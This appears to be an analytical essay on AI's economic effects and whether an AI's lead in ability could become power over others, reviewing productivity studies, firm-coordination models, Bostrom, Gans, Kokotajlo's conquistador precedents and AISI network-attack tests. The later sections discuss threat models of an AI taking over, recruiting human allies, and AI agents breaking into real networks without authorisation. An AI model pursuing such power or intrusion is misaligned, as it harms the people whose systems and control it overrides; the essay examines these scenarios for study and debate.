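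The effect on the economy depends partly on whether intelligence can substitute for physical work. AI can replace some physical activity, as when a video call replaces a flight. It can also help engineers design a better excavator, which raises the limit on what the operator can do. Kording and Marinescu accept that if technology kept turning physical tasks into virtual ones, the elasticity would rise and the saturation could disappear.

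### A lasting limit or a delay

Economists disagree widely even about AI's near-term effect on productivity. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be less than 1% more productive under the first estimate and about 7% more productive under the second.

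In Asia Times, Smith describes recent productivity growth as fairly robust but nothing amazing. This could mean that AI's usefulness has a low limit or that firms have only begun to use it. Kording and Marinescu favour the first explanation and review several studies they consider consistent with it.

Experiments on tasks such as writing and programming found that AI raised productivity by 15% to 56%. Studies of whole economies found much smaller gains. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used administrative data from Denmark and found that chatbots had no effect on employment at the firms that adopted them and saved the workers who used them about 3% of their time. Alexander Bick and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans in August and November 2024. Those who used AI reported that it saved them 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers, including those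 who didn't use it.

These findings are compatible. If somebody spends a tenth of her week writing, and AI makes her 50% more productive at it, she saves about 3% of the week. Part of the American gap is due to adoption. The total saving was 1.4%, but it would have been 5.4% if everybody had used AI and saved as much as the users did. These figures imply that AI users did only about a quarter of the work.

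Delayed access to AI can't explain the small savings among people who already used it. Those savings aren't good evidence of saturation either, where intelligence is so plentiful that more of it adds nothing, because a chatbot in 2024 could do only a small part of most jobs. A system that could do most of the job might help far more.

Kording and Marinescu also cite a report that only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own business, while 40% had introduced general-purpose ones. This looks more like a delay than a lasting limit, because a firm that can't get a tool to work learns little about how much a working one would help.

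Computers provide better evidence of a lasting limit, because firms have had decades to adopt them. Computing power was doubling every couple of years in the 1990s and 2000s, yet even when their contribution peaked in that period, information and communication technologies added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. But an extra point a year for 20 years makes an economy about 22% larger than it would otherwise have been. Those computers could also do only what programmers could specify in advance, so they left many weak links that AI might remove.

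Over the next few years, a delay in AI's economic effects should look different from a limit on them. If firms are merely slow, those that adopted AI early should pull further ahead of competitors as they learn to use it, even without better models. If physical work is the limit, their gains should level off while prices and wages rise for the physical work they still need. Data from 2024 are too early to show either pattern.

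### More copies and unwritten know-how

Smith thinks companies could raise output greatly by running more copies of AI, even if no copy is much cleverer than a person. He compares this to suddenly being able to manufacture land in any city. For physical tasks, companies can build robots, which better batteries have made more practical. The computer controlling a robot doesn't have to be inside it, so a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

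One reader of Noahpinion objected that people don't keep building other kinds of capital forever, because machines wear out and each extra one adds less, until another isn't worth its cost. Smith agreed, and said this is why he expects more machines per person rather than infinite output. Before industrialization, a typical person had a few tools and a couple of farm animals, whereas people now have a vast amount of machinery to help them. Smith expects AI to continue that trend.

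More copies would get around Chollet's limit on individual intelligence, but not the limit Kording and Marinescu describe. In their model, a million more copies only add intelligence, so they run into the same shortage of physical inputs, which the robots would relieve.

Smith's argument about unwritten know-how deals with the physical bottleneck more directly. Besides Zeiss's mirrors, he gives the example of rare earths, metals that are hard to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades collecting small tricks for doing this cheaply, and their American and Japanese competitors can't copy them quickly. Smith thinks AI could help these competitors catch up by learning from recordings of their own plants, which would then produce more with the same equipment and number of workers.

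Suppose half the workers in an industry are at firms twice as productive as the others. If the weaker firms caught up completely, the industry's output would rise by a third without any new inventions. But this would happen only once, and for lasting growth the best firms would have to improve faster too. Smith thinks they might, and imagines companies improving their processes five times as fast as they do now. He adds that easier copying could give firms less reason to innovate, because competitors would soon have whatever they came up with.

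A reader doubted that recordings would be enough, since a firm also needs to know why its employees do what they do, and sometimes there may be no reason. Smith answered that AI can notice many small details that people miss, but conceded that the idea is speculative. A company could test it by trying the method in one plant and comparing that plant with its others.

### Whether AI systems can work together

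Most production happens in organisations, so an AI's economic value also depends on how well it works with others. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studies this with a model of firms that can employ people, AI systems or both. The paper applies Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence to teams.

Imas and colleagues separate competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (how well someone works with others). In their main example, coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers have the reverse. A product needs both skills, so they measure competence with an average that the weaker skill pulls down strongly. A coder or a writer working alone scores 1.8 on that measure. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so it scores 5.

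An AI with a skill of 4 at both tasks would score 4, more than twice as high as any of these people alone. But the team would still outperform the AI if it were no better than they are at coordination. Comparing an AI with one person at a time can therefore greatly overstate how ready it is to replace a firm.

Coordination determines how large a firm should be. As a firm grows, its workers can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose more information each time they hand work over. If the workers' average coordination is $c$, output per worker in this example is highest when their number is

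$$m^{*} = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

Doubling everybody's competence doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged. Small improvements in coordination have a growing effect as $c$ approaches 1:

| Coordination | Best number of workers | Output per worker, at a competence of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

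Imas and colleagues think people can't get past 1 because they have limited attention and aims of their own. Copies of one AI might, since they can pass on everything they know about a job and all work towards the same goal. If they did, a single firm made up mostly of AI systems could suddenly outcompete many smaller ones. The numbers in the example are invented, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts.

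They use the model to explain why AI has changed the economy so little. In their view, current systems match or exceed people at many tasks but are still poor at coordinating. They cite 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, and in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. The agents lost information when handing over work, and they didn't check each other's results properly. AI has improved a lot since those studies, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

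This differs from the usual explanation that firms are slow to reorganise. If Imas and colleagues are right, even a perfectly managed firm couldn't yet replace most of its teams with AI, and making the AI better at each task wouldn't change that. But both problems may be real. When factories first got electricity, many owners just replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The larger gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Existing firms may need similar changes to benefit much from AI, whereas a new firm could organise itself around AI from the start.

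The model implies that employment would change gradually if AI replaced workers inside existing firms, but could change suddenly if firms made up of AI drove the others out of business. Demand would still limit how much an AI firm could sell. In one of the model's markets, buyers will pay nothing for units beyond the first 200. As the firm's AI systems became more competent, it would need fewer of them to supply everyone, and it would start to shrink.

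## When an advantage in ability becomes power over others

If one company's AI writes slightly better software than its rivals' AI, its customers gain only slightly, but the company might win most of its rivals' customers, because its gain depends on whether anyone else's software is better. In any contest of this kind, a small lead in ability could bring a lot of power, even if more ability did little for the world as a whole.

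### Small edges in long matches

Suppose a player has a 55% chance of winning each game against a certain opponent, whatever happened in earlier games. In a single game, the weaker player has nearly an even chance. Over a long match luck mostly cancels out, and the better player almost always wins:

| Chance of winning one game | 11-game match | 101-game match | 1,001-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
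| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

If the edge over even odds is half as large, the match has to be about four times as long for the better player to be equally sure of winning.

Chess ratings show how large such edges can get. The Elo formula uses two players' ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$, to predict the share of points that A will score against B:

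$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, with Komodo, which was probably the top-rated chess program in 2016, at 3358. Branwen concludes from Komodo's expected score of 0.94 that it would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

But an expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't the same as the chance of winning. Komodo would also average 0.94 if it won 88% of its games, drew the other 12% and never lost. Carlsen could then avoid losing the match only by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. So when draws are possible, the weaker player's chances can be even worse than in Branwen's figures.

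Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a strong club player's rating at about 1800 and the best programs' above 3600. By the rating formula, the club player would score about one point in 500 games against Carlsen, and Carlsen would score about one in 63 against a program rated 3600. The second figure is rough, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other. Still, Carlsen is probably further ahead of the club player than the programs are ahead of him, and even with the smaller gap, the weaker player scores almost no points.

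### Which conflicts resemble a long match

Investors and online fraudsters can make thousands of separate attempts, and one failure rarely prevents the next, so a small advantage can add up. Branwen says that an edge of 1% a year in the stock market is worth a billionaire's fortune.

Unlike chess games, wars and struggles for political control happen rarely, and the outcome of each changes the conditions of the next. The weaker side can also refuse to fight, find allies or change the rules.

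When winners carry their gains into the next round, a small edge can grow. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, says that even small advantages can compound extremely quickly. Whether they do depends partly on how much is at stake in each round. Suppose that the world contains 100 units of resources, and that a challenger starts with a few of them while an established power holds the rest. They fight until one side has everything. The table gives the challenger's chance of winning:

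| Challenger's starting share | Equal ability | Wins 55% of rounds, one unit at stake each time | Wins 55% of rounds, poorer side's whole stock at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 63% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 87% | 14% |

When the stakes are small, an able challenger with 5% of the resources is more likely to win than the side with 95%. But ability makes much less difference if the established power can force an all-out fight while the challenger is still small. In this model, resources protect their owner mainly by letting it force such a fight early.

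### From a lead to dominance

Small leads matter most in markets where one seller can serve everybody. A surgeon can operate on only a few patients a day, so the second-best surgeon in a city still has plenty of work. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the company with the best program can supply every buyer, and buyers have little reason to choose the second-best program at the same price.

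Small savings can also matter in ordinary businesses. Branwen gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2% of waste from its planning. If its profit margin is 3%, cutting costs by 1.5% raises its profit by about half, and it can use the money to undercut its rivals.

But a company with most of the sales doesn't necessarily get its way when others resist. Customers can leave for a better product, and a government can break the company up.

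In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for its owner to dominate the world. Whether a project gains one depends a lot on how fast AI improves while the project is ahead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of the runner-up on some measure of capability. If that measure doubles every year, the leader's score is only about 1.2 times the runner-up's. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 8, and if it doubles every week, it is about 8,000. Bostrom therefore thinks one project is much more likely to end up in control if AI progresses from the human level to far beyond it in days or weeks than if this takes decades.

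A large lead also doesn't guarantee that its owner will use it to dominate others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and many Americans would have opposed a war of conquest. An AI with goals of its own might not need anyone's support to use its lead.

Under certain assumptions, even a slight lead in ability would bring total control. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) models a world in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is slightly stronger than the strongest person, and always seeks more, ends up owning everything. This result depends on assuming that using power takes no resources and that the weak can't join forces. If they could, two people slightly weaker than the AI might easily defeat it.

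In the next version of the model, the AI starts with no power and has to use resources to gain it. It can rob the strong only after it has taken enough from the weak to build the extra strength it needs. Gans then argues that the AI might choose not to start gaining power. Suppose it can do so only by building a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would be stronger and have different goals, so it could take everything from the first. The first AI would then face the same problem of control that people face with AI, and it would do better not to build the second one.

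This also depends on strong assumptions. An AI that could improve itself directly, or build a successor that shared its goals, would not have that reason to hold back.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examined three historical examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and with a few thousand men at most he gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean trade.

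Kokotajlo argues that these men had better ships and weapons than their opponents, and more experience of this kind of conquest, but that their advantage was far smaller than a modern army's would be over a medieval one. An AI might therefore be able to take over without an overwhelming technological lead or a large share of the world's resources.

Historians attribute much of Spain's success against the Aztecs and Incas to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor along with a large part of the population. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities, which wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, did most of the fighting for Cortés. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war, which probably began after an epidemic killed the previous emperor and his heir.

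Disease can't explain Afonso's success, because people in Asia had lived with the same diseases for centuries. But he too had local allies, and he conquered ports rather than the large states inland. His attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

Kokotajlo also chose only successful conquests as his examples. Two years before Cortés landed, Maya soldiers defeated an expedition under Francisco Hernández de Córdoba and killed about half of his men. Pánfilo de Narváez led roughly 300 Spaniards into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. A modest lead in technology therefore made conquest possible but far from certain.

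Because allies were so important, the cases are less useful as evidence about weapons but perhaps more useful as evidence about AI. Cortés didn't need to be stronger than everybody in Mexico, because he could find people with a grievance and persuade them that they would gain by joining him. The Tlaxcalans may well have thought that they were using him. An AI could try to win over governments or companies in the same way if they wanted an advantage over each other.

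None of this is direct evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards and the Aztecs had the same kind of brain. They differed in what they knew, what they owned and which germs they carried.

### Authority, trust and tools

In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the thing to worry about is power, not intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Technology has made people vastly more powerful in this sense, though their brains are much the same as before. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, who would use AI as they have used earlier tools.

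Their definition of power is broader than the one that matters in a conflict. It includes draining a marsh, which modifies the environment whether or not anyone objects. If everyone gets the same tools, everyone can gain this kind of power without gaining power over anyone else. Their argument is therefore most reassuring if access to AI is fairly equal.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, doubts that everyone will adopt AI at a similar pace. Narayanan and Kapoor cite hospitals and courts that still use decades-old statistical methods because mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that the pace will depend on the most aggressive users, and that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. It cites contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. If a few such organisations adopt AI much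 sooner than everyone else, they could gain power over others.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale, particularly across species. AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by length and smaller by width, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. The joke is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't answer the claim that power depends on things other than intelligence.

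Patel (2026) says in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. This doesn't quite follow from Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers a very wide range of environments. Stalin achieved his goals as head of the Soviet state, but he might have achieved little in a physics laboratory or alone on an island.

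Patel has a better argument, which is that power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. By contrast, Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. But Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat other firms in ordinary competition, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everybody.

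One reader of Patel's essay replied that clever people and powerful people tend to be different people, but that this may not carry over to AI. People have to combine different talents to achieve anything large, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI might not need a leader to cooperate. The same system could also understand both physics and politics.

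The reply is plausible, but it assumes that copies will cooperate much better than the teams of AI agents that Imas and colleagues describe. Even copies that work well together would need help from people, as well as factories and money that mostly belong to others. Owners can refuse to sell, and courts and police usually support them. An AI would have to obtain what it needs by trade, persuasion, theft or force, and the first two depend on other people's consent.

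### Whether long-term plans reward intelligence

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. An engineer can test a bridge's design before anybody builds it, but a company's ten-year strategy may depend on thousands of people's decisions, and nobody can be sure it works without trying it. Such situations are chaotic enough that beyond some point even a very sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.

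Barak and Edelman add that people competing with a powerful AI could use other AIs for tasks such as writing secure software or designing machines, and keep the long-term decisions for themselves. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another staffed entirely by AI. If both have equally good engineers, any advantage the second firm has must come from better strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to add least.

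Their evidence includes the military test scores of Swedish men in different jobs:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
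| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |

Barak and Edelman say that processing information quickly isn't the key to leadership, because leaders would then come from the top 0.1% in that skill, about three standard deviations above the mean, and they clearly don't. But among chief executives, average ability scores rise with company size, so ability may help even in jobs that require long-term decisions.

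Suppose that companies chose the top 0.1% of people by adding up 16 unrelated traits that mattered equally. By a rough calculation, the people they chose would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is close to the figure for test ability among chief executives of large companies. So the data are consistent with test ability being useful but only one of many things that make a leader.

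Unpredictability also protects the weaker side less than it seems to. Two crews sailing across an ocean can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but the crew that reads each day's weather better will probably arrive first. Planners can revise their plans after each surprise, and one who notices surprises sooner can gain a little each time. Barak and Edelman's argument is more convincing for elaborate plans that fail if one prediction is wrong.

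One commenter on their essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so they would need to show that no such strategy exists. Another pointed out that scientists often pursue long-term goals. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

The comparison between the two firms still seems useful because it shows what people would need in order to keep up. The human-led firm would need AI engineers that were about as good as the all-AI firm's and that people could trust. Its chief executive would also have to decide quickly enough. If the all-AI firm could make a hundred sensible decisions in the time she needed for one, it might not matter that each of hers was just as good.

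### Whether leads last

A lead gives lasting power only if its owner can use it before others catch up. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that others will catch up first. They compare a developer whose spending on computing power grows 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" one who always spends $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from better hardware and training methods, which together make each dollar about four times as effective every year.

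They measure a model by its loss, a score that gets lower as the model gets better at predicting text. With $C$ for the effective computing power used in training, they assume that

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

No amount of computing power can bring the loss below 1.7. As both developers approach that limit, the gap between them has to shrink. If both start with $1,000, the formula gives:

| Years since the start | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Gap in loss |
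|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | about 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | about 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | about 200 million times | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. After ten years, the leader spends about $340 million on a model, but the gap is less than half its peak size. With an older estimate of how loss falls as computing power increases, the gap peaks after about ten years.

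Gundlach and colleagues find mixed support for this in data on real models. Models that cost users between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens have quickly caught up with the best ones on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But the model in the table is about the cost of training, and an AI model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. The researchers had no good data on training costs, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. On that measure, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

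The model also assumes that everyone gets the same training methods at the same time. A company that kept its best methods secret could stay ahead longer. The limit of 1.7 applies to predicting a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure what happens when AIs learn from their own data or by reinforcement learning, since there may then be no common limit to approach.

They also recognise that a small gap in loss could decide a contest, as a fraction of a second decides a race. An adversary will look for situations where the weaker model does badly, even if they are rare in ordinary text. Their calculations suggest that leaders keep an advantage longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, because small differences in accuracy compound.

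Open models, which anyone can download and run, give a more direct measure of how long leads last. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best models overall by an average of about three months. This is evidence that companies find it hard to stay far ahead. But most open models come from well-funded companies, so a short lag doesn't show that somebody with $1,000 could keep up. The estimate also covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released, as OpenAI did when it published its 722 manuscripts.

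Even if everybody had the same model, a company with a thousand times as many chips as its rival could run a thousand times as many copies. That advantage might matter more in a conflict than a slightly better model would.

### Breaking into computer networks

Attacks on computer networks are one of the few ways to test AI directly in something like a conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack that ends with full control of the network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

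There were too few attempts to tell which of the two successful models was better. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the comparison with Opus 4.6 shows how a moderate improvement can matter when only the final step brings full control. The average number of completed steps rose by little more than a third, while complete successes went from none to three in ten. The lead lasted only weeks before a second company had a model that could do the same.

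The simulation lacked much of what protects a real company, including staff watching for intruders and active security software, and it didn't penalise the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the models would succeed against a well-defended network. Outside simulations, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations without authorisation during 2026.

An attacker who gets into a network does not yet have power over its owner, who can disconnect machines, restore backups and call the police. Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find weaknesses, and they can start before a model's general release if its developer gives them early access. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write much more software that is provably secure. Attackers could still have the advantage if organisations take months to install a fix that an AI found in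 an hour.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether they can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender who notices the first failed attempt and blocks the rest reduces that chance to 30%.
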